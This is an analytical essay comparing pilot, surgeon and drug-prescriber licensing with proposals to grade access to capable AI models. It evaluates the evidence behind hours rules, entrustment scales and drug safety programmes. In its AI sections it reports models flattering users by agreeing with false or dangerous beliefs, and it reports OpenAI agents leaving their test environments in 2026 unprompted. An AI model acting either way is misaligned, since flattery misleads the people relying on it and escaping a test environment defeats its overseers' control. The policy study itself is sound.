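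The FAA can suspend or revoke a pilot's certificate even for conduct on the ground, such as a drug conviction, two drink-driving cases within three years, cheating in a knowledge test, or failing to report a drink-driving case within 60 days. Pilots must also carry photo identification and show their certificates to federal officials or the police on request. These rules make pilots answerable for their conduct, but they don't reliably detect a qualified pilot who means harm.

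### The aircraft and the airline need approval too

A pilot's certificate is one of three layers of approval. The FAA also approves an aircraft's design by issuing a type certificate, after the manufacturer shows through analysis, ground tests and flight tests that the design meets the safety standards for its class. Each aircraft built to that design then needs its own airworthiness certificate. A pilot's type rating relies on these approvals, because training for a type only makes sense if every aircraft of that type behaves in much the same way.

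The airline holds the third approval. Before a new American airline can sell tickets, the FAA examines its manuals, training, maintenance and managers, and watches it operate. An airline introducing an aircraft type new to this kind of service normally has to fly 100 hours of proving tests first. The FAA then issues an operating certificate, with detailed specifications of the aircraft the airline may use and the kinds of operation it may carry out. The airline must keep checking its own pilots and run a safety management system, which includes confidential reporting by staff.

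Each layer covers risks that the others handle badly. A skilled pilot can't inspect the inside of an engine before departure, and a well-designed aircraft won't stop an airline from rostering an exhausted crew. In the case of the Boeing 737 MAX, the design layer failed. Two of these aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after an automatic system acting on data from one faulty sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down. Both crews were licensed, and stricter pilot licensing couldn't have fixed the main fault, so regulators around the world grounded the aircraft.

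By comparison, OpenAI's route into Daybreak for organisations is something like an operator's certificate without an individual pilot's licence beneath it.

### Drones and the risk of the operation

Most of these rules grade a person or a machine, but the European Union's drone rules, in Regulation 2019/947, grade the flight. They sort flights into three categories and require more of the operator as the danger to other people increases.

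Flights in the open category need no advance permission. The category covers drones under 25 kilograms that stay within the pilot's sight, below 120 metres and away from crowds. The pilot of a drone under 250 grams may only need to read the instructions, while heavier drones usually require an online course and a 40-question test. To fly a drone of up to four kilograms near people, the pilot must also practise and pass another theory exam. The drone must still normally stay at least 30 metres from anyone not involved in the flight, or five metres in a low-speed mode.

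A flight that breaks one of the open category's limits, for example by going out of the pilot's sight, usually falls into the specific category. If the flight fits a standard scenario, the operator only needs to submit a declaration. Otherwise, the operator must assess the risk and get authorisation from the national aviation authority. The usual method places the flight on one of six levels, based on how much harm a falling drone could do, given its size and the number of people below, and on the chance of meeting another aircraft. At higher levels, the operator must provide stronger evidence that its equipment, procedures and crew are reliable.

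The certified category covers flights that carry passengers, some flights that carry dangerous goods, and flights by large drones over crowds. Its rules are close to those for airlines. The drone and its operator must be certified and, where appropriate, the pilot must be licensed.

A drone pilot can therefore move from the open category into the specific one by flying her drone out of sight over a hill. Her skill hasn't changed, but the flight could now hurt people she can't see. Anthropic's Specialized Access tier is similar in that a team already trusted to attack ordinary company systems needs further approval to test a power grid.

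The drone rules also avoid some needless vetting. If every drone pilot had to meet the standard for the most dangerous flights, a farmer photographing a field would need something like an airline's paperwork. But the rules rely, at least at first, on the operator's own description of the flight, so an operator who misjudges or misstates the risk can end up in too low a category.

### Colgan Air 3407 and the 1,500-hour rule

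Flight hours are easy to count, but they measure skill only indirectly. The best-known test of whether they measure it well enough began when Colgan Air flight 3407 crashed on its approach to Buffalo, New York, on 12 February 2009, killing all 49 people on board and one person in the house it hit.

The turboprop had slowed until a device shook the control column to warn of an approaching stall. The captain should have lowered the nose and added power, but he pulled the column back and the aircraft stalled. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, gave his response as the probable cause. It also criticised the crew for not monitoring their speed and for chatting during the approach, and Colgan for its procedures.

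Both pilots had flown more than 1,500 hours, the captain 3,379 and the first officer 2,244. However, the captain had only about 111 hours in that type of aircraft, while the first officer had 774. He had also failed several flight tests, some before and some after Colgan hired him, and had not told the company about all the earlier failures.

After a campaign by the victims' families, Congress passed the Airline Safety and Federal Aviation Administration Extension Act of 2010. First officers had previously needed only a commercial certificate, which a pilot could get with 250 flight hours. The law required all airline pilots to hold an airline transport certificate, which took 1,500 hours, and the FAA put this requirement into effect in 2013. The law also led to better stall training, new fatigue rules and a shared database of pilots' records.

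The crash is weak support for an hours rule, since both pilots would have met it on the day. Both had joined Colgan with fewer than 1,500 hours, so the rule would have made them build more experience before carrying airline passengers. But it would have delayed the captain's career without addressing his record of failed tests.

### Evidence for and against the rule

Supporters of the hours rule, including the largest American pilots' union, point to the accident record. Accidents on scheduled American passenger airlines killed only two passengers between the Colgan crash and January 2025, when a regional jet and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. But this record can't isolate the effect of the hours rule, because the new training and fatigue rules arrived during the same period, technology improved, and fatal accidents had already become much rarer before 2009.

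There is better evidence that experience matters in general. *Age, Flight Experience, and Risk of Crash Involvement in a Cohort of Professional Pilots* (Li, Baker and colleagues, 2003) followed 3,306 commuter and air-taxi pilots, aged 45 to 54 at the start, from 1987 to 1997. They had 66 crashes in 12.9 million flight hours. After adjusting for age, pilots who began with 5,000 to 9,999 hours had a 57% lower risk of crashing than those who began with fewer. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 13% to 79% lower. The benefit levelled off at around 10,000 hours.

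The study supports the idea that experience protects pilots, but not the choice of 1,500 hours. Its least experienced group included pilots with up to 5,000 hours, and everyone in it was middle-aged. A new 23-year-old first officer with 400 hours is a very different case. Some of the gap may also exist because weaker pilots left the profession before building up many hours.

*Pilot Source Study* (Smith, Bjerke and colleagues, 2010) looked at pilots closer to the threshold. It examined how the backgrounds of 2,156 pilots hired by six regional airlines between 2005 and 2009 related to their performance in the airlines' training. It measured success by whether pilots completed the course and how little extra training they needed. Pilots with 500 to 1,000 hours were among the best performers, as were flight instructors and graduates of accredited university flying programmes. Pilots with more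 than 1,500 hours did not do better, which suggests that hours are not a good guide to readiness.

This result may partly reflect who gets hired, since airlines that hire people with few hours presumably choose the most promising, while some applicants with many hours may have had trouble getting hired. The study also measured success in training rather than safety in service, which might depend more on experience with bad weather and broken equipment. Several of the researchers worked at universities that train pilots and benefit when regulators give credit for degrees. Still, the study provides no evidence for a fixed minimum of 1,500 hours.

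The FAA's economic evaluation of the 2013 rule similarly found no measurable relationship between the 1,500-hour requirement and accidents. Accidents are so rare that a true effect could be too small to detect, so the result doesn't prove that the requirement is useless. It does mean that Congress imposed a large burden on new pilots, up to 1,250 extra hours of flying, without much evidence for the 1,500-hour figure.

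An hours rule can miss a pilot's history of failed tests, as a later crash showed. In 2019 an Atlas Air cargo jet dived into a bay near Houston, killing all three people on board. The first officer, who had about 5,000 hours, more than three times the minimum, had accidentally activated the automatic go-around mode, become disoriented and pushed the nose down. Like Colgan's captain, he had a history of failures in training and had concealed some of it from his employer. In both crashes, the record of failed tests was a better warning than the pilot's total hours. The NTSB criticised the FAA for taking so long to set up the pilot records database that Congress had ordered in 2010.

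### Counting hours or testing competence

Pilots with the same number of hours can have very different experience. Many new pilots build their hours by teaching beginners in light aircraft, which sharpens some skills but gives them little practice with jets, ice or a two-person crew. Under the rules in eCFR, a pilot in an approved programme can also count time as a flight engineer, who manages an aircraft's systems without flying it, at one hour for every three, up to 500 hours. Few modern airliners carry flight engineers, so the provision matters little in practice, but it shows that total hours can be a loose measure of flying skill.

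The FAA accepts that good training can replace some flight hours. From age 21, pilots can get a restricted airline transport pilot certificate with 750 hours if they are military pilots, 1,000 if they have an approved four-year aviation degree, or 1,250 if they have an approved two-year one. Holders can be airline first officers but not captains. These reductions are sensible, though the exact figures look no better founded than the standard 1,500 hours.

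Other parts of the American system rely very little on hours. A pilot certified for single-engine aeroplanes who wants to add twin-engine ones generally does not have to train for a fixed number of hours, but an instructor must find her competent and she must pass a practical test.

Competency-based training extends this approach to a whole career. Instructors define what a pilot must be able to do, such as control the aircraft manually, manage workload and communicate with the crew, and she moves on when they assess that she meets those standards. In 2006 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, introduced a licence of this kind, called the multi-crew pilot licence. Candidates train from early on to be airline co-pilots, with much of the training in simulators. They still need at least 240 hours, but simulated flight counts towards the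 total. Many countries recognise the licence, although the United States doesn't issue it. European airlines also employ first officers with a conventional commercial licence and only a few hundred hours, and the international minimum of 1,500 hours applies mainly to captains.

Competency-based training measures skill more directly, but it needs good assessors and someone to act when a pilot keeps struggling. Colgan's captain eventually passed the tests he had failed. An examiner who sees only the successful retake has little reason to stop such a pilot, so an airline needs the full history to recognise a lasting weakness.

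## How medicine grades surgeons and restricts dangerous treatments

American medicine relies on senior surgeons to decide what a trainee may do next. They watch her successes and failures at work for five years, whereas an examiner sees a pilot for only a few hours. After training, she needs permission from both the state and the hospital where she wants to operate. Some drugs require further permission.

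### From medical school to chief resident

A student who wants to become a general surgeon normally spends four years at medical school after a first degree. She sits the first two parts of the national licensing examination and helps to care for patients, but can't decide on treatment by herself. She then starts a residency, a paid training post in a hospital.

The Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME) sets the rules for residencies. In surgery, ACGME (2026) requires 60 months of training and at least 850 major operations. The resident must do at least 250 operations before her third year and 200 in her last year, as a chief resident. She must guide junior colleagues through at least 25 operations.

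Like a pilot's flight hours, these totals measure exposure rather than quality, so ACGME also requires regular assessment. Teachers must watch the resident work and give her feedback in every department she rotates through. A committee of at least three teachers reviews her assessments twice a year and advises the programme director, who decides whether she moves up. She also takes a written exam every year, but her programme shouldn't base promotion decisions on the results alone.

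### Three levels of supervision

While residents do part of the work, a fully qualified surgeon, the attending, remains responsible for the patient. ACGME distinguishes three levels of supervision:

- direct supervision, where the supervisor is physically present for the key parts of the resident's work with the patient
- indirect supervision, where the supervisor isn't watching but is immediately available to advise or to come and supervise directly
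- oversight, where the supervisor reviews the work afterwards and gives feedback.

First-year residents start under direct supervision. For tasks the programme specifies, they remain directly supervised until they have demonstrated competence, and the programme must document that they have. The University of Minnesota's *Supervision Policy* lists the tasks its first-year surgical residents may do under indirect supervision. Senior residents provide some of that supervision.

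The right level of supervision depends on the patient as well as the resident. A resident who can manage a healthy 30-year-old alone may need her supervisor in the room for a frail patient with the same condition. ACGME's *Common Program Requirements (Residency) including FAQs* (2026) allow some specialties to count live remote monitoring as direct supervision. The surgical rules don't, which makes sense because a supervisor on a screen can't take over the instruments. In September ACGME (2026) proposed a major revision of the common requirements, which would take effect in July 2028.

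### Removing a gallbladder in five steps

In 2005 Olle ten Cate, a Dutch researcher in medical education, proposed organising training around "entrustable professional activities" (EPAs). An EPA is a unit of work that a supervisor can observe and then hand over to a trainee who is ready for it. Treating a patient with appendicitis is an EPA, but communicating well is not, because it is a quality of the person. Entrustment is the supervisor's decision that a trainee may do such a task with a stated degree of supervision.

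The scale that grew out of ten Cate's work has five steps, and removing a gallbladder shows how they differ. Surgeons usually do this operation through small cuts, using a camera. They free the gallbladder from the liver and cut the duct and artery that connect it to the rest of the body. The main danger is that they cut the bile duct, which drains the liver, after mistaking it for the gallbladder's smaller duct. Repairing that injury may require major surgery.

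1. The trainee observes. She watches the attending operate and learns to recognise the anatomy, but does none of the cutting.
2. She operates under direct supervision. The attending stands at the table, confirms that she has found the right duct before she cuts it, and can take over at once.
3. She operates under indirect supervision. The attending is close by but not watching, so she must notice for herself when scarring hides the anatomy, and call for help in time.
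4. She operates unsupervised. She decides whether the patient needs surgery, performs it and deals with any complications.
5. She supervises others. She guides a less experienced trainee and judges how much to let him do.

The same resident might be at step four for a routine gallbladder removal, step three if the gallbladder is badly inflamed, and step two for a bowel operation. The steps can also overlap. A chief resident who guides a junior colleague takes on part of the role in step five while an attending is still responsible for the chief resident's own work.

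A trainee needs more than technical skill to move from step two to step three, because the supervisor has to trust her to recognise trouble and admit it. Ten Cate and his colleague Carrie Chen later argued that supervisors should consider a trainee's integrity, reliability and humility as well as her ability. An entrustment decision is therefore partly a judgement of character, and counting a trainee's operations isn't enough to make it.

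In American hospitals, payment rules limit how much independence residents gain before they graduate. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, generally pays the attending surgeon for an operation only if he or she is present for its critical parts. A new surgeon may therefore have had little practice at deciding alone whether to operate. ACGME nevertheless requires residents to show, before they finish, that they can do common core operations, including those for gallbladder disease, under indirect supervision or oversight.

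### The American Board of Surgery adopts entrustment

The American Board of Surgery, which certifies surgeons, tested five entrustable professional activities (EPAs) at 28 residency programmes from 2018 to 2020 and launched a full set of 18 for general surgery in July 2023. The Board's *Entrustable Professional Activities (EPAs)* attributes the change to problems with how surgery had long inferred competence, which was from case logs, exam results and programme directors' statements. It calls the results "highly variable and questionably worthy of the public trust". The Board was arguing for its own reform, but it was also criticising the system behind its own certificates.

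The American Board of Surgery (2023) gives training programmes a four-level scale for assessing residents: limited participation, direct supervision, indirect supervision and practice ready. After watching a resident, the assessor records how much to trust the resident next time. The pilot version of the scale had a fifth level, supervising others, which the Board dropped, presumably because a surgeon can be ready to practise without being ready to teach.

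In the American Board of Surgery's *General Surgery Entrustable Professional Activities with Milestone Mapping*, the gallbladder activity covers evaluating and managing the patient as well as operating. Assessors rate the phases of care separately, so a resident could be rated practice ready for operating but still need supervision when deciding who should have surgery.

Attendings and residents completed 134,894 of these short assessments in the first year, according to *Experience With EPAs During the Year of Progressive Engagement*. Gallbladder disease accounted for 10,770, the most of any activity, and severe pancreatitis for only 131. Supervisors are therefore gathering good evidence of residents' skill in common operations but very little for some rare and dangerous conditions.

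Residents' average entrustment ratings rose with each year of training, for every activity and in every phase. A valid measure of skill would show this pattern, but assessors usually know how senior a resident is, so their expectations may also have influenced the ratings. Stronger evidence would link residents' ratings to the outcomes of patients they treated after qualifying.

So far, the assessments don't decide who becomes a surgeon. The American Board of Surgery will require residents in 2029 to have at least one assessment for each activity and phase. It plans to start setting standards in February 2027, and might require particular levels of entrustment from 2030. Until then, a resident could in principle collect low ratings and still qualify for the Board's examinations, if she completed her cases and her director vouched for her. (Some writers have proposed licensing medical AI itself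 through similar steps.)

### Licence, certificate and privileges

A surgeon who has finished training deals with three bodies, and each gives a different kind of permission or recognition.

| | Who grants it | What it covers | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| State licence | State medical board | The practice of medicine in that state, with no list of procedures | Medical degree, all three parts of the national examination, one to three years of residency, background checks |
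| Board certification | Specialty board, such as the American Board of Surgery | Recognition as a specialist | Completed residency, written and oral examinations |
| Hospital privileges | The hospital's governing body, advised by its doctors | Named procedures at that hospital | Training, recent cases, references, disciplinary record |

A medical licence is so broad that a dermatologist could legally attempt heart surgery. The main barriers are that no hospital would let her and no insurer would cover her. Specialty certification is voluntary, although many hospitals and insurers require it, and surgeons have up to seven years after residency to get it.

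Privileging is the most specific of the three. A hospital might allow a new surgeon to remove gallbladders and repair hernias but not to transplant livers. If she later wants to operate with a surgical robot, she usually has to complete extra training and do her first cases with an experienced colleague watching. Privileges resemble a pilot's type rating, but they apply only at the hospital that granted them. A surgeon who changes hospitals must apply again, and the new hospital may ask for more or fewer cases.

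Another weakness of privileges is that they apply only inside the institution that grants them. A doctor may need only her licence to do cosmetic surgery in her own office, unless the state regulates office surgery or she uses a facility that sets its own conditions. AI developers have a similar problem if they restrict a capability that users can get elsewhere.

### How hospitals review a surgeon's results

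American hospitals commonly use two kinds of review, which the Joint Commission, the main hospital accreditor, introduced in the late 2000s. After granting a surgeon a new privilege, the hospital conducts a focused review, in which a colleague may watch her first few operations or go through the records afterwards. Ongoing review then takes place, usually several times in each renewal period, and compares her patients' complications, infections, deaths and repeat operations with those of her colleagues' patients.

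If a worrying pattern appears, the hospital conducts another focused review. It can then require retraining or supervision, or restrict or withdraw the privilege. Even without a problem, the surgeon must apply to renew privileges when they expire after two or three years.

Hospitals must report restrictions that last more than 30 days to the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal database, and must check it when a doctor applies for privileges. The data bank makes it harder for doctors to leave a bad record behind by moving, much as the database that Congress ordered after the Colgan crash does for pilots.

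These reviews are less powerful than they sound because each surgeon does few operations and serious injuries are rare. Studies usually report that surgeons injure the bile duct in around 3 of every 1,000 gallbladder removals. A surgeon with three times that risk who does 50 removals a year would still have about a 64% chance of causing no such injury in a given year. Reviewers therefore have to rely on more common complications, on several years of data, or on watching the surgeon operate. They may also be the surgeon's friends or competitors, and because they are looking for poor work, they can miss the rare doctor who means harm.

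### How much licensed surgeons differ

In *Surgical skill and complication rates after bariatric surgery*, Birkmeyer, Finks and colleagues (2013) tested whether surgeons' technical skill explained their patients' results. Twenty weight-loss surgeons in Michigan each submitted one video of themselves performing a gastric bypass. At least ten other surgeons, who didn't know who was operating, rated each video from 1 to 5 on several aspects of skill. The researchers compared these ratings with complications in an audited registry of 10,343 patients, adjusting for how sick the patients were before surgery.

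Patients of the surgeons in the bottom quarter for skill had complications 14.5% of the time, compared with 5.2% for the top quarter. Their death rates were 0.26% and 0.05%, respectively. The lower-rated surgeons took an average of 137 minutes to operate, compared with 98 for the top quarter. Sharma notes in *Better Surgeons Get Better Results* that their patients were also twice as likely to need another operation.

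All of these surgeons were licensed and had hospital privileges for the operation. Hospitals use privileges to keep out doctors with no surgical training, but patients were still almost three times as likely to have complications with the lowest-rated surgeons as with the highest-rated. Other surgeons could see part of this difference from one video alone.

The size of the gap is uncertain. Each quarter contained only five surgeons, so one or two could have shifted its average a lot. The surgeons volunteered, according to UTMB, a Texas medical school, and chose their own videos. Weaker surgeons may have stayed away, in which case the gap among all surgeons would be larger. Better-rated surgeons may also have had more practice or stronger teams, so the study doesn't prove that skill with the instruments caused the whole difference.

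In a follow-up, *Surgical skill in bariatric surgery* found that the same kind of bypass ratings did not predict complications after sleeve gastrectomy, a simpler operation that removes much of the stomach without rejoining the bowel. Complication rates were 5.7% for the top quarter of surgeons, 6.4% for the middle half and 5.5% for the bottom quarter, and chance could explain the differences. The top quarter still operated faster. They also did 240 weight-loss operations a year, compared with 105 for the bottom quarter, which supports the suspicion that practice accounts for some of the original result.

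*Surgical Skill and Complication Rates after Bariatric Surgery* (2014), a letter replying to the first study, had already warned that the study's finding might not hold for operations with less standard techniques. Together, the two studies support judging surgeons on the operation they want to perform, as privileging tries to do. They also suggest that strict grading is most useful for difficult operations, since the lowest-rated surgeons did as well as the highest-rated on the easier one.

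### Permission to prescribe dangerous drugs

A medical licence alone doesn't let a doctor prescribe every drug. Federal law sorts drugs with a potential for abuse into five schedules. Schedule I drugs, such as heroin, have no accepted medical use. Schedule II includes strong painkillers such as oxycodone, and the later schedules have progressively lighter controls. To prescribe drugs in Schedules II to V, a doctor needs authority under state law and a registration from the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), which she must renew every three years.

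DEA registration has more to do with accountability than skill. A doctor's registration number goes on her prescriptions for controlled drugs, so investigators can trace the prescriptions to her. The DEA can revoke her registration if she loses her state licence or breaks drug laws. Since June 2023 she has also had to complete eight hours of training on addiction, but only once.

For some other drugs, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires a safety programme called a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy, or REMS. Many of these programmes only require information for patients or doctors. The strictest require prescribers to be certified for that one drug. Prescribers usually have to read the safety material and sign an agreement to follow the rules, and sometimes also pass a short test. The programme may also certify pharmacies and enrol patients. Thalidomide, which treats a blood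 cancer but causes severe birth defects, has had such a programme, with pregnancy tests for women who could conceive.

Certification to prescribe a single drug is narrower than any surgical privilege and much easier to get. It ensures that the prescriber has been told about a specific danger and has promised to guard against it. Congress has removed one such certification requirement, for an addiction treatment, and the FDA has removed another, for a psychiatric drug. The results give some idea of what effect these requirements had.

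### The end of the buprenorphine waiver

Buprenorphine is an opioid that doctors use to treat addiction to stronger opioids. It relieves withdrawal and lowers the risk of a fatal overdose. Under a 2000 law, doctors needed a waiver, known as the X-waiver, to prescribe it for addiction. They normally had to take eight hours of training, and each could treat only 30 patients at first. The law therefore made buprenorphine harder to prescribe for addiction than oxycodone, an opioid that can cause addiction but required no such waiver.

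Congress abolished the X waiver in December 2022. Any prescriber with a DEA registration covering Schedule III could then prescribe buprenorphine (*Impact of Federal X Waiver Removal on Buprenorphine Prescription Patterns*, 2025). Supporters hoped that having more prescribers would get more people into treatment.

University of Michigan's *It's easier now to treat opioid addiction with medication* reports that more than 53,600 clinicians prescribed buprenorphine in December 2023, 11,500 (about 27%) more than a year earlier. But the number of patients stayed close to its 2022 level of between 810,000 and 830,000 a month. If it stayed at about 820,000, the average fell from more than 19 patients per prescriber to about 15. This Week in Addiction Medicine (2025) also reports a fall in patients per prescriber after the waiver ended, based on a separate study of prescribers.

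Results over a longer period were similar. Pew Charitable Trusts' *More Reforms Needed to Boost Buprenorphine Uptake* (2025) describes research in which the number of patients grew from May 2021 to December 2022, then stalled and even dipped in the months after the waiver requirement ended. The number of prescribers kept growing until the end of 2024, especially among nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

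The before-and-after comparison may mislead because states were rechecking at the same time who qualified for Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. Some patients may have lost their insurance just as more clinicians became free to treat them. Insurance clearly matters here, since by 2024 uptake was more than 35% lower in states that hadn't expanded Medicaid than in states that had.

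*Examining the Impact of Eliminating the X Waiver on Buprenorphine Dispensation* (2024) reduced this problem by comparing counties within Pennsylvania, where the same state policies applied. If the waiver had limited treatment, removing it should have helped most in counties with few waivered prescribers. The study found no significant effect there. In the counties hit hardest by the opioid epidemic, it estimated an extra rise of 1.6% in dispensing, with a 95% confidence interval from a 10.2% fall to a 13.4% rise. A moderate benefit is possible, but a large one is unlikely.

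An earlier, smaller change had a similar result. In 2021 the federal government dropped the training requirement for clinicians treating up to 30 patients with buprenorphine. Open Minds' *Relaxation Of Prescriber Training Requirements Did Not Increase Use Of Buprenorphine* describes a study that tracked waivers, prescribers and patients in 33 communities before and after the change and found that it did not increase use of the drug.

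The waiver was apparently not the main obstacle by the time Congress removed it. Stigma, insurance and pharmacies that don't stock the drug can keep a patient from treatment even when a willing prescriber is nearby. Removing the waiver 20 years earlier might have had a larger effect, since it could have changed which doctors learned to treat addiction. The figures also measure access rather than safety, so we can't tell from them whether the training had prevented any harm. For AI developers that report how many defenders they have approved, the buprenorphine case suggests that approving more people may not lead to more defensive work.

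### Why the FDA dropped the clozapine programme

Clozapine is generally considered the most effective drug for schizophrenia, according to The Medical Letter (2025), and doctors use it mainly when other drugs have failed. It can cause severe neutropenia, a potentially fatal shortage of the white blood cells that fight infection. In 2015 the FDA set up a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) that required prescribers, pharmacies and patients to enrol. Prescribers had to report the results of regular blood tests, and pharmacies had to check a patient's status before dispensing the drug.

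Psychiatric News' *FDA Announces Elimination of Clozapine REMS* (2025) reports that the FDA's advisers voted 14 to 1 in November 2024 to eliminate key parts of the programme. In February 2025 the agency stopped expecting people to take part, and it formally removed the programme on 13 June.

The drug was still dangerous. The FDA (2025) describes a review that used 20 years of data to assess whether the risk had changed since 1989, whether doctors understood it better and to what extent they were doing the blood tests. It concluded that the risk is highest in the first months and never reaches zero. But doctors now seemed to know about the danger, and medical training and health systems had made monitoring more routine. Patients and carers also told the advisers that the programme sometimes got in the way of treatment.

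The FDA therefore kept the warning and still recommends the blood tests, but pharmacists no longer need proof of them before dispensing the drug. This is a sensible way to remove a barrier, since the agency first checked whether people would take the precaution voluntarily. However, it places more trust in each prescriber, and a careless one can now skip a test without a pharmacist noticing.

FDA's *Information on Clozapine* predicts that access will improve. Buprenorphine is a reason for caution, but its waiver limited who could prescribe, whereas the clozapine programme could interrupt the supply of a patient who was already doing well on the drug. Ending the programme may therefore help existing patients even if few new doctors start to prescribe. It will take longer to find out whether ending it also leads to more missed blood tests and more deaths from infection, because severe neutropenia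 is rare.

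## The argument from pilots and surgeons, premise by premise

Proposals to license AI users borrow from several licensed activities besides flying and surgery, and they don't all aim to prevent the same harm. A 2023 essay in Time uses the American military as its model, because it lets hundreds of thousands of people, most of them under 30, handle powerful weapons. The military regulates the technology, the users and their units. Depending on the task, service members must complete courses, apprenticeships and oral exams before they drive a ship or fire a weapon. An aircraft carrier and its pilots must also qualify together, and an officer authorized to release weapons still needs the captain's permission to launch certain types.

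For AI, the essay recommends vetting users to keep out people with bad intentions, and training users to prevent honest mistakes, such as a lawyer relying on ChatGPT to prepare a legal brief. People doing especially risky work, such as designing biological agents, might need a personal identifier like a driving licence number, so that courts could trace misuse. The essay concedes that qualifications would shut some people out, add bureaucracy and vary between jurisdictions, and that they might hinder a determined criminal without stopping them. But it argues that without qualifications, society would have to rely entirely on rules for engineers, which would also be slow and never sufficient.

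A proposal for an "AI driver's licence" would require less of users. They would take an online course, pass a test and show identification, with no background check, and the whole process might take five to twelve hours. Its supporters concede that people could use foreign services instead, that the scheme might strengthen monopolies, and that it would do nothing about a model that behaves dangerously on its own. The Business Times' *Give our children a licence to think* also compares AI with driving, but applies the comparison to children, arguing that unstructured chatbot use can weaken their ability to solve problems.

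HackerNoon's *The Five Tiered Access Structure* explicitly mentions pilots and surgeons. It proposes five tiers, from a free, heavily filtered service to an unrestricted one by invitation. To reach the middle tier, users would pay $100 to $200 a month and take a 40-minute psychological screening for risks such as suicide and violence. The article expects complaints of discrimination but argues that preventing a single suicide or attack would outweigh them. The screening resembles a pilot's medical certificate more than a pilot's licence, because none of the tiers requires proof that the user can do a particular job.

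The fullest version is Codex Americana's *The Competence Gate* (2026), a position paper on a personal blog. Its main concern is flattery. Developers train models to give answers that people approve of, so a model may agree with a user's false or dangerous belief, and an unprepared user may take this as confirmation. The paper proposes that an independent body license users by their competence, as other bodies license surgeons and pilots. It concedes that copied models would be hard to control, that AI companies might take over the licensing body, and that the harm falls first on the user, which is a weaker reason to restrict freedom than harm to others. It answers the last objection by arguing that everyone suffers when much of the public can't tell its own reasoning from a chatbot's flattery. This paper and the HackerNoon article are both self-published, so they show that people make the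 argument but lend it little authority.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei uses the aviation comparison differently, to argue that models should be certified as aircraft are. He hardly mentions pilots. He compares frontier models to cars, airplanes and drugs, and wants a regulator modelled on the FAA. Amodei runs Anthropic, which vets its own users, but here he proposes that outside experts test the models and that the government have the power to block unsafe ones.

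The case for grading users can be put as five premises and a conclusion:

1. Some uses of capable models can gravely harm people other than the user.
2. Whether a use does harm depends partly on who the user is.
3. Tests can identify users with the relevant qualities.
4. Grading people by such tests has made flying and surgery safer.
5. Using AI resembles flying and surgery in these respects.
6. Therefore, developers or regulators should grade access to capable models.

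### Premise 1: harm to other people

Cybersecurity gives this premise its best support. An attacker with a working exploit can shut down a hospital or a water company whose patients or customers have never used the model. Amodei also wants regulators to test AI models for help with biological weapons, for loss of control, and for automated research that could speed up the other dangers.

But most uses of AI don't endanger other people. Ten of the 14 cases that Codex Americana lists concern harm to the users themselves, including several suicides after long exchanges with a chatbot. Aviation rules are more lenient when people risk only their own lives. In the United States, anyone may fly a single-seat powered ultralight weighing less than 254 pounds without a pilot's certificate, as long as they avoid congested areas and follow a few other rules.

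This objection doesn't refute the premise, because the premise concerns only some uses. For the same reason, the premise supports only a narrow scheme. It can justify checks on people who want help breaking into computer systems, but not a licence for everyone who uses a chatbot.

### Premise 2: the difference the user makes

Mint's *AI’s expertise paradox mustn’t get lost in India’s enthusiasm for AI diffusion* gives a good example of why the user matters. A cardiologist and a patient both ask a model about drug interactions and get the same confident answer, which contains an error. The cardiologist can check it against what she knows, but the patient can't. Similarly, a senior lawyer may recognise a precedent that the model invented, while a junior colleague might put it in a brief.

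These are accidents, while the most serious uses in premise 1 are mostly deliberate. Expertise doesn't make a malicious user safer, and may make them more dangerous. The risk therefore depends separately on the user's ability to notice errors and on whether they intend good or harm. Aviation and medicine test ability thoroughly but barely test intention.

Better machines might also make the user's skill less important. In *Capability Is Getting Cheap. Incompetence Is Getting Dangerous*, Goble quotes a test pilot who told students that a Cessna, a small propeller plane, is in some ways harder to fly than an F-22 fighter. The F-22's computers work out the adjustments needed to carry out the pilot's command, while a Cessna pilot has to coordinate them herself. If AI develops the same way, the strongest models could be the easiest to use well, and a developer that reserved them for experts would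 be giving them to the people who need the help least.

Goble draws a different conclusion. The fighter's automation frees a trained pilot to think about the mission, but someone who has never learned to fly would be a confused passenger. This seems right for work where the user still has to decide what to do with the result, but less convincing when the model carries out a whole task by itself. OpenAI's agents left their test environments in the summer of 2026 without a user telling them to, and licensing users could not have prevented that.

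### Premise 3: whether tests can find the right people

Some of the relevant skills are easy to test. A penetration tester earns the OSCP certificate by breaking into practice machines, which is close to the work she will do with the model. Codex Americana suggests testing whether users can recognise a confidently wrong answer and whether they treat a model's answers as claims to check. An examiner could plant errors in a set of answers and count how many each candidate finds.

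Finding errors depends on knowing the subject. A cardiologist who notices a mistake about drug interactions may be no better than her patient at noticing one about contract law, so a general AI licence would certify more than any single exam could measure. Someone who checks carefully in an exam may also be careless at the end of a long day. And a person could pass a test of judgement while stable, then use the chatbot during a manic episode.

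Tests of character and mental health also often rely on evidence that the candidate supplies. HackerNoon's screening includes standard depression and anxiety questionnaires, in which people report their own symptoms. Doctors use these with patients who generally want help, but an applicant who wants access has a reason to give whatever answers will get it.

Supporters can reply that medicine already solves part of this problem by approving people for one procedure at a time and watching them work over months. The reply is fair, and it supports separate approvals for separate kinds of work, which is how Anthropic treats security and biology. But separate approvals would replace the simple licence that makes the analogy attractive. None of these proposals reports a trial of its test, and Codex Americana leaves the design to a later paper.

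### Premise 4: whether grading has made people safer

Commercial flying and surgery are far safer than they were a century ago, but licensing arrived together with better machines, drugs and training. To separate the effect of licensing from the effects of these other changes, researchers need to compare places that introduced a licence at different times.

Anderson, Brown and colleagues (2020), in *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health*, found such a case in American midwifery. Between 1900 and 1940, states and cities introduced midwifery laws that differed in timing and detail. The researchers compared these places and estimated that requiring a licence reduced deaths among mothers by 7% to 8%, and may have reduced infant deaths slightly. The comparison is persuasive because medical progress that reached the whole country at once would not produce this pattern, although places that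 passed the laws early could also have been improving in other ways.

The researchers call their result the strongest evidence so far that licensing can improve consumers' health. They wrote in an earlier version of the study, *The Effect of Occupational Licensing on Consumer Welfare*, which had an estimate of 6% to 7%, that they knew of no previous econometric evidence on licensing and consumer safety. If none existed, governments had licensed doctors for generations, and pilots for decades, based largely on common sense.

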